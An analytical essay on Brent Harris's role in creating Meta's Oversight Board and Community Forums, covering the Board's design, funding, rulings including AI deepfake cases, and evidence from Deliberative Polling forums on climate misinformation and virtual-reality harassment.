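# Brent Harris on Meta's Oversight Board and Community Forums for AI

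## Who Brent Harris is and what the job at Meta involved

Brent Harris is an American lawyer who led the creation of Facebook's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions about posts. Later, as Vice President of Governance at Meta (the name Facebook's parent company took in 2021), he announced its Community Forums, in which samples of ordinary people discuss a policy question and advise the company. The Board and the earliest forums dealt with content moderation, or how a platform decides which posts to remove, limit, label or leave up. Meta has since asked the forums about AI as well.

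Harris came to this work from environmental policy. He holds three degrees from Stanford, the last in law (2009), and began his career as a fellow at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grant-maker. After law school he served as counsel to the presidential commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon spill, investigating the management and regulatory failures behind it. He then became vice president for operations at ClimateWorks, a climate foundation, and later a senior partner at Redstone Strategy Group, a consultancy. According to Concordia's *Brent Harris*, a conference biography dated 26 August 2022, at Redstone he was an "architect" of partnerships to support amending the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, so "architect" may overstate his role.

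Facebook hired him in late 2017 or early 2018, and gives January 2018 as his start date. The host of an undated podcast, The Business Download's *Consensus In Conversation With Meta*, says the move came about because Harris knew Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, through work on a problem facing California.

### The governance team

Harris ran a team that Facebook first called the Governance and Strategic Initiatives Team. In 2020 it had about ten direct employees, and dozens of people elsewhere in the company spent part of their time on its work. By August 2022, according to Concordia's biography, Harris was directing 50 people from business, policy, and trust and safety (the work of keeping users from harm). The team clearly grew, but perhaps not fivefold, because the 50 may include shared staff, who were not counted in the earlier ten.

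The team reported to Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran Facebook's global affairs, and Clegg reported to Zuckerberg. Having only one layer of management between a project and the chief executive was unusual at Facebook, and outsiders took it as a sign of commitment. It also made the work depend on Clegg's and Zuckerberg's interest. Oreskovic reported Clegg's departure in January 2025 in *Meta's powerful policy boss Nick Clegg is out*. Joel Kaplan took over the policy job, and he is now leaving too, as Allen reported in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (2026).

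In 2019 most of Harris's job was setting up the Oversight Board. Some of his staff worked out how to find and vet Board members, while others drafted the documents that set the Board's powers. Another group planned the Board's staff, case-handling software and internal rules. A launch team prepared training for the members, and an outreach team presented the idea around the world.

The outreach began badly. At the first workshop, in Singapore in February 2019, Facebook gathered about forty people without a presentation or any structure. It expected them to say what they thought of the Board, but they had come expecting to hear what the Board would be. The organisers rebuilt the programme for the next day, and the new version became the standard one. Guests read a hypothetical case, applied Facebook's written rules to it, argued, and voted on whether the post should stay up. The Facebook employees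 who sat with them and ran the exercise also looked for possible Board members, people who listened and would change their minds in conversation.

Like the workshops, the later Community Forums used small groups, a shared packet of reading and a vote. But Facebook had invited experts, campaigners and journalists, who had a professional stake in the subject, to the workshops, whereas a forum draws on the general public.

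### The problem, and two remedies

Facebook's speech rules apply to billions of people, who did not elect the people who write them. Governments have limited power to change this, because the First Amendment limits what the state may require of anyone's speech rules in the United States, and no country's law covers all of a worldwide platform. According to *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, a December 2025 review in the technology newsletter Platformer, Zuckerberg in practice had the final say over every post before the Board existed.

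By 2018 few people outside the company were content with that. That March, Facebook acknowledged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on its users, as many as 87 million by the company's later count. Foreign interference in the 2016 American election and the use of Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, had already done damage. The company had started to build the governance team in January, before the scandal, and Harris turned to the Board afterward. In November 2018 Zuckerberg announced the plan for the Board, writing that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety alone.

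Harris told an interviewer in Farrar's *Brent Harris on Facebook's Approach to Content Oversight* (2019) that because Facebook is a private company, "we shouldn't hold the full responsibility for content decisions" affecting more than two billion people. In the same answer he asked for government regulation, so at this stage he was presenting the Board as one of several outside checks.

A user who has exhausted Facebook's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision, and Meta can refer hard cases itself. The Oversight Board (2026) describes itself as 20 experts from around the world who make binding decisions on individual pieces of content. Meta has agreed to carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. The Board also issues policy recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly but need not follow.

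A Community Forum gathers people with no special knowledge, gives them reading material and access to experts, lets them discuss the subject, and records their recommendations. It does not judge cases. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Harris called the recommendations non-binding and promised that Meta would publish the results with a response and an explanation of any action it took.

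Of everything these two bodies produce, only rulings on particular posts bind Meta. Yet Meta's *Governance Innovation* page, updated in May 2025, presents the forums as a way to "place more control in the hands of users". The forums give users a voice, perhaps an influential one, but "control" is the wrong word because Meta may decline their advice.

### How Deliberative Polling works

For the global forum that Harris announced in November 2022, Meta used Deliberative Polling, a method that James Fishkin, now a professor at Stanford, devised in 1988. Most people have little reason to study a policy question because their single opinion will hardly affect the outcome, so ordinary opinion polls collect reactions to headlines. Fishkin wanted to find out what a representative group would think after studying the question.

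Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* sets out the basic procedure, to which Fishkin and Luskin add some detail in an explainer they wrote before a Europe-wide poll:

1. Researchers draw a random sample that represents the population in question, whether a city, a country or the whole European Union.
2. The people in the sample answer a questionnaire before they have read or discussed anything for the event. Their answers are the baseline.
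3. Organisers send them briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal, and publish the same materials so that outsiders can check the balance.
4. Participants meet in small groups, each with a trained moderator. Random assignment to the groups keeps like-minded people from clustering. Each group talks the issue through and settles on questions it wants answered.
5. In plenary sessions, experts who disagree with one another, and often politicians, answer the groups' questions.
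6. Participants fill in the original questionnaire again. The change between the two sets of answers is the main result.

The changes can be large. In an August 2011 South Korean poll on unification with the North, the share of participants who thought South Korea should have nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

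A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that the discussion caused the change. News breaks during the weeks of an event, and people may answer differently simply because they have seen the questions before. Researchers can deal with this by adding a control group: similar people who answer both questionnaires and do not deliberate. They then subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

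effect of deliberation = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose the Korean poll had included a control group, and support for nuclear weapons in that group had fallen from 53% to 48% over the same days. Deliberation would then account for 14 of the 19 points.

A control group can't show that the briefing was fair or the experts well chosen, because its members don't read the briefing or meet the experts. It also can't show that the participants represent the public. People who accept an invitation to discuss policy for a weekend may differ from those who decline, even if their age, sex and education match the census. The lab's claim that the new opinions are those "the public would reach" if better informed depends on a fair briefing, well-chosen experts and representative participants.

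The method's founders are confident that it usually does. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005), Fishkin and Luskin concluded from studying their own invention that ordinary people can deliberate, that they benefit from it, and that the process neither biases nor polarises their opinions. Fishkin has directed or advised every Deliberative Poll on the lab's list, more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and fees from the trademarked name support the lab's research. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but evaluation by people with less invested in the method would still be useful.

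Unlike participants in the classic in-person weekend, those in Meta's version met by video on a Stanford platform, which made a worldwide sample affordable. Meta chose the subject, and the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy, ran the 2022 event in consultation with the Stanford lab. Outside advisers checked the briefing materials for neutrality.

In *Governing social media*, an op-ed in The Hill from the second half of 2022, Harris wrote of participants "agreeing on a set of non-binding recommendations". That is how a citizens' assembly works, and it fits the small climate pilots he was describing. In a Deliberative Poll, participants don't have to agree. The result is a count of their individual answers, so a forum can end with a majority for a proposal and a large minority still against it.

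### What Harris wrote, and what others signed

The public record of Harris's views runs from 2019 to 2022, and most of it consists of company announcements. They are good evidence of what Facebook had decided and of the reasons it gave, and weaker evidence of what Harris would have argued on his own account. The signed texts are these:

- 1 April 2019: Harris's *Getting Input on an Oversight Board* opened a six-week public consultation on the Board's design.
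- 27 June 2019: Harris's *Global Feedback and Input on the Facebook Oversight Board for Content Decisions* gave the results. More than 650 people from 88 countries had attended workshops and roundtables, and over 1,200 submissions had come in from the public.
- 17 September 2019: Harris's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* presented the charter, the Board's founding document. On the same day Harris's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* explained how Facebook would find the members.
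- December 2019: Harris's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* announced the trust that pays for the Board, and an initial $130 million.
- 28 January 2020: Harris published the proposed bylaws, in a post that a human-rights website republished as Harris's *Facebook proposes bylaws for Oversight Board's operations & procedures*.
- Second half of 2022: the op-ed in The Hill reported on the climate pilots and argued for giving users a part in making the rules. It mentions a funding decision of "this past July", and Behavioural Insights Team's *Who should make decisions regarding governance of a social media platform* called it recent when Meta announced the global forum that November.
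- November 2022: Harris announced that global forum, on conduct in closed virtual spaces.

Harris's interviews reveal a little more of his reasoning. The Chatham House conversation with Farrar, on 16 July 2019, gives his fullest explanation of why a company should give up decisions at all. Two months earlier, and three years before the first forum, he had said that Facebook would now consult outsiders before launching products that touch on social issues, adding, "I believe you will see the company do this more and more." These remarks come from an article of 9 May, extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook seeks feedback regarding independent oversight board to review content decisions*. He also led a press call on the bylaws, transcribed in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), and gave a fifteen-minute address in Dubai on 30 March 2022, recorded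 in World Governments Summit's *Brent Harris*. In September 2022 he discussed the climate pilots with Platformer, in an interview that also circulates as *Facebook user written moderation rules experiment*.

The texts Harris signed deal with the Board, climate content and the metaverse, Meta's term for shared virtual worlds, but not with AI. Clegg signed Meta's June 2023 announcement that it would hold a forum on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The forum met on 28 and 29 October 2023, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*. Jennifer Broxmeyer, a lawyer, signed Meta's account of the results in April 2024. Palo Alto JCC's *Jennifer Broxmeyer*, the community centre's profile of its chair, describes her as Meta's Director of Governance and the leader of its work on the Oversight Board. Clegg and Broxmeyer, not Harris, therefore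 signed Meta's arguments for consulting the public about AI, though those arguments follow closely from what Harris had written about social media.

The op-ed and the November announcement are the most recent sources that list Harris as Vice President, and no later biography or news report appears to give his current job.

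## Harris's case for the Oversight Board and the critics' answers

In the 2019 interview with Farrar, Harris said the Board would take some of the responsibility for speech off Facebook. It would "extend decision making beyond the company itself and beyond Silicon Valley", and people whom Facebook did not usually consult would help to design it. He said these people had already spotted many problems, so the result should be stronger than anything the company could launch alone. Harris's September 2019 post on the charter opened with a quotation from Clegg, who made the further claim that the Board would improve Facebook's decisions.

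Harris claimed only limited power for the Board. Facebook could delegate only the power it held, and it had to obey the law wherever it operated, so the Board could not replace national law. The Board would interpret situations where "laws do not yet apply". Harris supported Zuckerberg's call for regulation of harmful content, privacy, election protection and data portability (moving one's data between services). But he doubted that governments were in the best position to design or understand products, and said they did not always understand the technical issues well. He also opposed breaking up Facebook, arguing that moderation needs large investments, which a break-up would not strengthen.

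If Facebook holds too much power over speech, somebody else should have a share of it, but it doesn't follow that Facebook should design the body that gets the share, pay for it, and decide how much power to hand over. Harris's doubt about governments only partly answers this objection, because a board of outside experts has a similar weakness, in that it learns how Meta's systems work largely from Meta. A lot therefore depends on the details of the board's design.

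### How Facebook built the Board

Facebook published a draft charter in January 2019, then collected opinions on it through the workshops and the public consultation. Harris credited the consultation with several features of the final charter and bylaws: Facebook would not name every member itself, the panels deciding cases would generally follow earlier rulings as precedent, and the Board would get its own staff and a fast track for urgent cases.

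Civil society groups had repeatedly asked for the Board to hear cases that raised legal questions, but Facebook did not agree. Heather Moore of Harris's team told reporters on a January 2020 press call, according to Facebook's transcript, that the Board could not take cases that might expose its members or the company to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. The consultation seems to have changed the Board's procedures more than the range of cases it could hear.

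Facebook cannot take back the money it pays into the trust that Harris announced in December 2019. The trust owns a company that employs the members and staff, and its trustees approve the budget and formally appoint members. They may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling. Facebook "could not fire us for decisions it did not like", as the Board put it in the Oversight Board's *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*

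Facebook had more influence over the choice of members. Harris described a search through recruitment firms and a public portal, then a law firm's check for conflicts of interest, interviews, and a review of the group's diversity. The check ruled out current and former employees, their spouses, large shareholders, serving government officials, and lobbyists for governments. Facebook then chose the co-chairs, who worked with the company to choose the other members. The Board would lead its own recruitment only after that. Ingram (2020), in *Facebook lays out the rules for its new Supreme Court for content*, pointed out that many will doubt the Board is impartial if Facebook picks the people who pick everyone else.

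Harris had hoped the Board would take its first cases early in 2020, but Facebook named the first 20 members that May and the Board began work in October. *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020), a critical report by the advocacy group Accountable Tech, included the delay in its timeline. When a Le Monde reporter asked about the delay, Harris replied that Facebook was vetting candidates as strictly as judicial nominees.

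Facebook also drafted the bylaws, the Board's working rules. Harris said it would have been unfair to make new members spend their first months writing them, and that the Board could later amend them without Facebook's input.

### From appeal to ruling

Harris, in *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook’s Oversight Board*, his January 2020 post on the bylaws, set these time limits:

- A user who has exhausted Facebook's own appeals has 15 days to go to the Board.
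- The Board decides, and Facebook acts, within about 90 days.
- Facebook carries out a ruling on a post within 7 days of the decision.
- Facebook answers any policy recommendation publicly within 30 days.

Meta now has 60 days to give that answer, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's December 2025 account of its first five years. Urgent cases have a separate limit of 30 days after the Board accepts them. At first, users could appeal only when Facebook had removed their own posts. Since April 2021, they have also been able to challenge other people's posts that the company left up.

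A recent case of that kind began in November 2025, when a Facebook user posted a short video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. She had not said this, and the video was apparently AI-generated. The councillor and one other person reported it, and both later appealed, but Meta's systems did not send the video to a human reviewer at either stage. The other person then took the case to the Board. When the Board raised the video with Meta, the company concluded that it broke no rule and did not need an AI label.

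The Board overturned that decision on 17 September 2026 in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. The majority held that the video accused refugees as a group of serious crimes, which Meta's hate-speech rules forbid. A minority read it as an attack on the councillor's supposed views and thought political speech deserved more protection. The members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Most wanted a "High Risk" AI label, some wanted a milder label, and others wanted the video removed as misinformation.

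Outside review clearly changed the outcome here, but it is harder to say whether it improved the outcome, because the experts disagreed. The review was also slow. The ruling came about ten months after the posting, and by then the video and the photo album it belonged to had drawn more than 5,000 views.

A companion case shows Meta's side of the process. It concerned an AI-altered video in which a women's health campaigner appeared to give advice she never gave. The Board selected the case on 18 June 2026 and ruled 91 days later, again overturning Meta's decision to leave the video up. In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta committed to comply within seven days and, where technically possible, to act on identical posts in the same context. It said it would respond to the Board's recommendations after reviewing them.

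In such a case, only the Board's order to remove the video binds Meta. In the councillor's case, the Board also asked for wider use of the high-risk label, measures to slow the spread of deceptive AI content, heavier penalties for accounts that keep sharing it, and data on how often Meta applies its labels. Meta may refuse these requests. In January 2021, one of the Board's first rulings required Facebook to restore a French video promoting hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment. Facebook restored it but publicly refused to change its approach to COVID misinformation.

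### Blame, money and scope

Some critics suspected from the start that Facebook wanted someone else to blame. Kate Klonick, a law professor, chronicled the Board's creation without taking Facebook's money or signing a nondisclosure agreement. Klonick (2020), in *The Facebook Oversight Board*, warned that the Board might serve as a "convenient scapegoat" for controversial decisions. Moore nearly confirmed this suspicion on the press call when she said that Facebook looked to the Board to find the right balance on speech, so that the company would not be "really drawing that line". Harris had been more careful, saying that Facebook should not hold the *full* responsibility, which implied that it should keep some.

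Gowder (2023), in *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*, treats this objection as a point in the Board's favor. Politicians often press executives to bend the company's rules, and executives can resist that pressure if the Board takes the blame for unpopular but correct rulings. Gowder discloses having done paid work for Facebook on the 2019 consultation report, but the argument is good as long as the Board applies the rules.

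In 2021, Facebook asked the Board to review its indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. The Board upheld the suspension but told Facebook to replace the indefinite term with a penalty from Facebook's own rules. Facebook chose two years. Platformer describes this as punting the decision back to Meta. The Board also seems to have refused to be the scapegoat, because Facebook had to choose the penalty and answer for it.

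In September 2020 harsher critics set up a rival, the Real Facebook Oversight Board. Founded by the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr, the group had 25 members, including the Nobel-winning journalist Maria Ressa and Shoshana Zuboff, a prominent critic of the technology industry. It neither had nor claimed any authority over Facebook. When the official Board overturned four of the first five decisions it reviewed, mostly restoring posts, the group complained that the Board was setting a troubling precedent for human rights. In the Trump case it argued that Facebook had skewed the process in how it framed the referral. Facebook accused the group of undermining its efforts. The complaint about the early rulings concerns their content, and a fully independent board could have made the same rulings. The complaint about the referral bears more directly on Harris's case, since Facebook does decide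 which questions to send to the Board.

Meta funds the Board through a trust, and in 2022 it added $150 million to the initial $130 million, which is consistent with Gowder's total of almost $300 million. Gowder finds this arrangement tentatively convincing until the trust's money runs out. Members might still shape their rulings with future jobs in mind, though the Board reduces that risk by not signing its decisions. Klonick was less forgiving by 2025, telling Platformer that the funding makes members less willing to push back because for many of them the post is "just a very nice paycheck".

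The trust protects members from punishment for a particular ruling, but Meta can still decline to fund the Board for another term. Facebook recognized this problem early. In January 2020, Moore said that after two or three years of financial reports from the Board, the company would start discussing an endowment to make the Board financially independent. In December 2025, the Board described itself as funded up to 2027, so Meta has evidently not set up the endowment and must soon decide whether to provide more money.

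Platformer's December 2025 review makes a strong case that something kept the Board quiet, whether or not it was dependence on Meta. That year, reporters and former employees revealed that Meta's policies let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, and that the company expected to earn $16 billion in 2024 from scams and advertisements for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this. The Board issued no response to either revelation. Paolo Carozza, one of its co-chairs, agreed that it had room to speak more generally, but said the comparison with a court had made members reluctant to comment outside their cases.

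The Board has since become bolder. On 20 October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement, without waiting for a case, that criticised Meta for removing the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his country's campaign (Oversight Board, 2026). One statement cannot settle the matter, but it counts against the view that Meta's funding keeps the Board from criticising the company. The judgement of Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar and persistent sceptic, does too. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) doubts the Board's larger promise but grants that it has achieved "meaningful independence" from Meta.

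Meta also controls what the Board may review, and has so far widened that scope. The Board can now consider posts that Meta has left up, warning screens, and posts on Threads, Meta's text-based network. In 2026 it began a pilot in which it reviews decisions to disable accounts. Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that in June the Board raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans people. In 2019 Douek proposed that the Board also oversee the algorithms that recommend posts. Gowder agrees, arguing that short-term profit most tempts the company to break its own rules when it recommends posts. The Board's 2025 account of its scope does not include this power.

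### The small caseload

Before the Board had any members, Douek (2019) correctly predicted in *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* that the Board would hear too few cases to give individual users anything like due process. The Board published a little over 200 decisions in its first five years, and Platformer's *The Oversight Board spins its wheels* criticized it for hearing only three cases in one quarter. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate-speech rules.

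In January 2020 Harris wrote that, given the volume of cases, the Board would probably choose those with the greatest potential to guide Facebook's later decisions. Carozza now more bluntly calls it "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much in themselves. On this view, a case matters because it lets the Board ask for changes that affect many users.

Some of those changes have been large. The Board's five-year account gives three examples with numbers:

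- Meta allowed protesters to post a slogan against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that its rules had treated as a threat. Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.
- Meta relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr"), which had caused more removals worldwide than any other single word. Daily posts that contained it and drew over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%.
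- Meta let users who had broken a less serious rule for the first time take a short lesson instead of a penalty. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson after seeing the notice over three months in early 2025, and more than 80% of them finished it.

The increases in posts are before-and-after comparisons, so events in Iran or Gaza could account for part of them. The figure for the lessons is more reliable because it counts people who avoided a penalty, more than 2 million in three months. The Board could not have reached that many users by judging their posts one at a time.

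More members would help with the caseload only up to a point. Harris planned for 40. Meta still promised 40 in *Creating the Oversight Board* in November 2024, but the Board had 21 members in December 2025 and 20 in July 2026. Gowder points out that if the Board grew to handle many more cases, staff would end up making decisions for members, or separate panels would contradict one another. Gowder would rather have ordinary users in each region hear appeals first, with the Board above them, because judging a post often takes local knowledge that a small group of experts lacks.

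### Advice that Meta can refuse

If the Board's influence comes mainly from its recommendations, it depends largely on how many of them Meta carries out. In December 2025, the Board said Meta had carried out 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counted 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025. That count can include recommendations Meta refused, so it measures something different from the Board's figure.

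The Board's 75% figure probably includes partial or continuing work, which would make it generous. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and 2 as needing no further updates. The 66 in progress or long-term make up a fifth of the 326 recommendations. If the Board had counted only finished work, Meta could have refused or dropped no more than about one recommendation in twenty. That seems too few, since the Board acknowledges that Meta has declined some of its advice.

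A recommendation counted as "implemented" may still lack its most important part. In 2023 the Board asked Meta for a framework to evaluate how it protects elections, with public reporting. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had built one. The Board's five-year account lists this as progress but notes that the Board had not yet seen the framework in use. In the October 2026 statement, the co-chairs complained that Meta still published no measures of how well its election enforcement worked. Meta reported how many accounts it had removed and how many advertisements it had stored, but these figures measure activity rather than accuracy.

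Nobody outside Meta can force it to follow the Board's decisions. When a reporter asked in 2020 who would hold Facebook to them, Moore pointed to the Board's annual reports and Facebook's duty to respond in public. Gowder doubts that publicity is enough, because users and advertisers would have to care about a breach and act together. It has been enough so far for rulings on single posts, which require very little of the company. The Board says that Meta has kept its promise to honour them.

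Meta has much more at stake when it changes its rules. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced an overhaul, saying that Meta's safeguards had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship. Meta began to allow users to call gay people mentally ill and to refer to women as property, and it stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the company gave no data on error rates. Platformer reports that the announcement "blindsided" the Board. The Board's first statement still welcomed Meta's plan to revise its fact-checking. By April the Board was more critical and made 17 recommendations about the overhaul. But in two closely watched cases about anti-trans rhetoric, a divided Board let Meta leave the posts up.

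The design Harris described did not require Meta to consult the Board before changing its rules, and in January 2025 Meta chose not to consult it. Later that year, Meta sought the Board's advice on whether and how to expand Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, to other countries. So the company can consult the Board on a major policy when it wants to.

Klonick reluctantly gave the Board a C when Platformer asked her to grade it, but said she would still have gone ahead with it. She explained that campaign groups with a complaint once needed to know someone at Facebook, but can now make their case to the Board in public. Carozza thinks this matters most in the global South. Platformer adds a less flattering explanation, that the Board may do the most good where Meta's leadership cares least.

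## Harris's case for consulting ordinary users and the first Community Forums

The Oversight Board brought outside experts into Meta's decisions, but nobody chose those experts to represent the people who use Facebook. In 2022 Harris began to argue that ordinary users should have a say too. He made the case in three places: an interview in Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* that September, his op-ed in The Hill, and the November post in which Harris announced a worldwide forum. Put together, the argument runs like this:

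1. Meta should not decide alone what people may say online. Too few companies hold too much power over speech, and lawmakers have not written the rules that would limit it.
2. Experts are not enough. The people who use a technology should help to shape its rules.
3. Ordinary people who have studied a hard question can weigh the trade-offs, and people with opposing views can agree on an answer, even across countries.
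4. Meta should therefore ask such groups for recommendations and let the recommendations inform its rules.

The first premise comes from Harris's case for the Board. He mostly asserts the second, but Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who studies how platforms shape public debate, had already given a reason for it. According to Platformer's *To build trust, platforms should try a little democracy*, Ovadya proposed in 2021 that platforms put policy questions to assemblies of users chosen by lottery. Experts would brief the assembly, so the company would still benefit from their knowledge, and the outcome would have a popular mandate that a panel of experts cannot give. Ovadya thought such a mandate mattered more for writing policy than for the Board's court-like rulings.

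To support the third premise, Harris cited precedents, including assemblies that had dealt with "amending the constitution in Ireland" and "changing the election system in parts of Canada". The Canadian example is a poor one because assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario proposed new voting systems, but neither proposal passed its referendum. In Ireland, too, the assemblies advised and voters made the final decision on the constitution. Meta's users get no such vote, so the company decides what to do after a forum.

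Harris is unclear about whether the forums make decisions or only advise Meta. His November post introduces them as "a new method for making decisions" and a few paragraphs later calls their recommendations non-binding. These descriptions are consistent only if "making decisions" means helping Meta make them, which is how the post's own summary puts it. In one sentence of the Platformer interview, Harris likewise said that people could "make some of the hard decisions" and "inform how we proceed". The difference matters for the first premise because a forum keeps Meta from deciding alone if that means deciding without listening to anyone, but not if it means holding all the authority.

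### The climate pilots

Meta first tried the idea between February and April 2022. It hired BIT to run three online assemblies, two in the United States and one international, with participants from the US, Brazil, France, India and Nigeria. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* puts the total at 257 Facebook users, while Harris said around 260 and Platformer reported about 250.

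The groups discussed climate posts that may mislead people but contain no false claim for a fact-checker to debunk. Meta would not give Platformer an example. Platformer's own hypothetical was a user with a big following asking, in winter, why it is cold if climate change is real. Over three days the participants heard briefings on Meta's policies, climate misinformation and freedom of expression, talked in small groups, and voted on four options. Meta could do nothing, reduce the spread of such posts, prohibit them, or inform users, for example with a warning or a label stating an authoritative fact.

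All three assemblies put informing users first. Participants generally opposed showing the posts to fewer people or making them harder to share, because they thought this would reduce discussion of climate change. Some wanted Meta to be firmer with users who claimed expertise they didn't demonstrate.

Harris found the agreement "striking", and BIT called it surprising, given how far apart the participants had started. It is less surprising given the options they had. BIT reports that Americans split over which option they liked least, with some strongly against doing nothing and others against prohibition. Informing users was the mildest action on offer, which made it a natural compromise between the two groups. Neither BIT nor Harris gave the vote counts, which would show how large the agreement was.

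BIT acknowledged two weaknesses in the design. It had not told participants how well each option was likely to work, and some participants had trouble telling misleading posts from false ones, even though the question depended on that distinction. The pilots show that a few hundred strangers can discuss a divisive subject civilly and reach a preference, but they are weak evidence that the preference was well informed.

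In September, Meta refused to tell Platformer what the groups had decided, saying only that all three had reached a similar consensus. On the same day, BIT wrote that the groups wanted Meta to take "some action to curb the spread" of problematic climate content. Readers would naturally have taken this to mean limiting the posts, which participants had mostly opposed. BIT corrected that impression the following month by publishing the options and the outcome, and Harris then described the result in his op-ed.

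When BIT asked what would follow, Meta said it had worked the lessons into several continuing efforts, including collaborations with climate communication researchers, a tool for finding trustworthy climate information and linking to it in comments, its existing Climate Science Center, and a web page explaining its policy. That November, Meta (2022) also said the results had "helped inform" its approach to climate content. These steps matched what participants wanted. But Meta was already informing users about climate change, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the assemblies changed its approach or only endorsed it. A recommendation to restrict posts would have been a better test of whether the assemblies could change Meta's approach.

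Afterwards, 80% of participants said users like them should have a say in policy. BIT added that participants' support for repeating the exercise depended on Meta acting on their recommendations.

### The metaverse forum

The second experiment was far larger. In December 2022, Meta, BIT and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked people in 32 countries how to deal with bullying and harassment in virtual reality, especially in "members-only" spaces. People choose to join these spaces and may expect privacy there, which is a reason for Meta to stay out. But harassment may do more harm in an immersive world than on a screen, and the company that runs that world may be the only one able to stop it.

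Fourteen polling firms recruited a sample meant to represent the world's social media users, with China the main exception. The published totals differ because they count different things:

- Stanford's "more than 6,300" refers to people who deliberated and filled in both questionnaires. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, give the exact number, 6,342, along with 6,101 in a control group.
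- The figure of 7,863 in Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, covers everyone the organisers assigned to at least one discussion room, whether or not they finished.
- Meta lists a "representative sample" of 6,488 and does not explain it.

About four in five of the people assigned to a room completed both questionnaires. Those who dropped out may have been less interested in the subject or less happy with the event. The number of languages is uncertain, since Stanford's announcement gives 23 and both later papers give 19.

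Software ran the small groups. It displayed a queue of speakers, cut each turn off at 45 seconds, prompted people who had stayed quiet, and let the group vote to move on. The schedule gave each participant five hours of small-group discussion over four sessions, but the totals that Gelauff and colleagues report work out to an average of about 2.4 hours per person assigned to a room. That is not long for eleven topics, though there were also plenary sessions with experts.

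Replacing human moderators with software seems to have made little difference. Gelauff and colleagues describe a later trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

Participants considered 56 proposals. The table shows how support changed for nine of them. All nine concern members-only spaces, and all but the first concern spaces with repeated bullying or harassment.

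| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
| Notify users when they enter such a space | 76% | 85% |
| Require creators to take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Take action against creators | 57% | 67% |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Stop creators from making money from the space | 49% | 54% |
| Stop creators from inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
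| Ban creators from making more members-only spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Stanford concluded that the participants' recommendations were "not punitive", because they declined to endorse the last four measures in the table. That is fair for three of them, but a majority ended up in favour of cutting off creators' income. Support for every measure in the table rose over the weekend, including the harsher ones.

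The shifts look larger as percentages than on the 0-to-10 scale participants used to rate each proposal. The average rating for video capture rose from 6.8 to 7.3, so many people must have moved a short way from neutral to in favour. Stanford's summary gives no control-group figures for these proposals, so readers cannot subtract the change that would have happened anyway. Two days of discussing harassment might also make almost any remedy look more attractive.

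Goyal and colleagues did use the control group, and their results complicate Harris's third premise. Disagreement, measured by the variance of the answers, grew among deliberators on 28 of 71 survey questions (39%). In the control group it grew on only two, and only slightly. On the typical question, disagreement fell by 4.0% among deliberators and by 6.8% among people who only answered the same questionnaire twice. Deliberation reduced disagreement on some questions and increased it on others. This isn't a failure, since participants in a Deliberative Poll aren't asked to reach consensus, but it doesn't support Harris's claim that forums lead people with opposing views to agree.

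The same paper tests whether the ranking of participants by how much they liked a proposal changed between the first and second sets of answers. It uses Kendall's tau, a standard statistic equal to the share of pairs of participants who keep their order minus the share who reverse it. Tau is 1 if nobody changes places and about 0 if the second set of answers is unrelated to the first. The median was 0.248 for deliberators and 0.296 for controls, and the ranking changed more among deliberators on 69 of the 71 questions.

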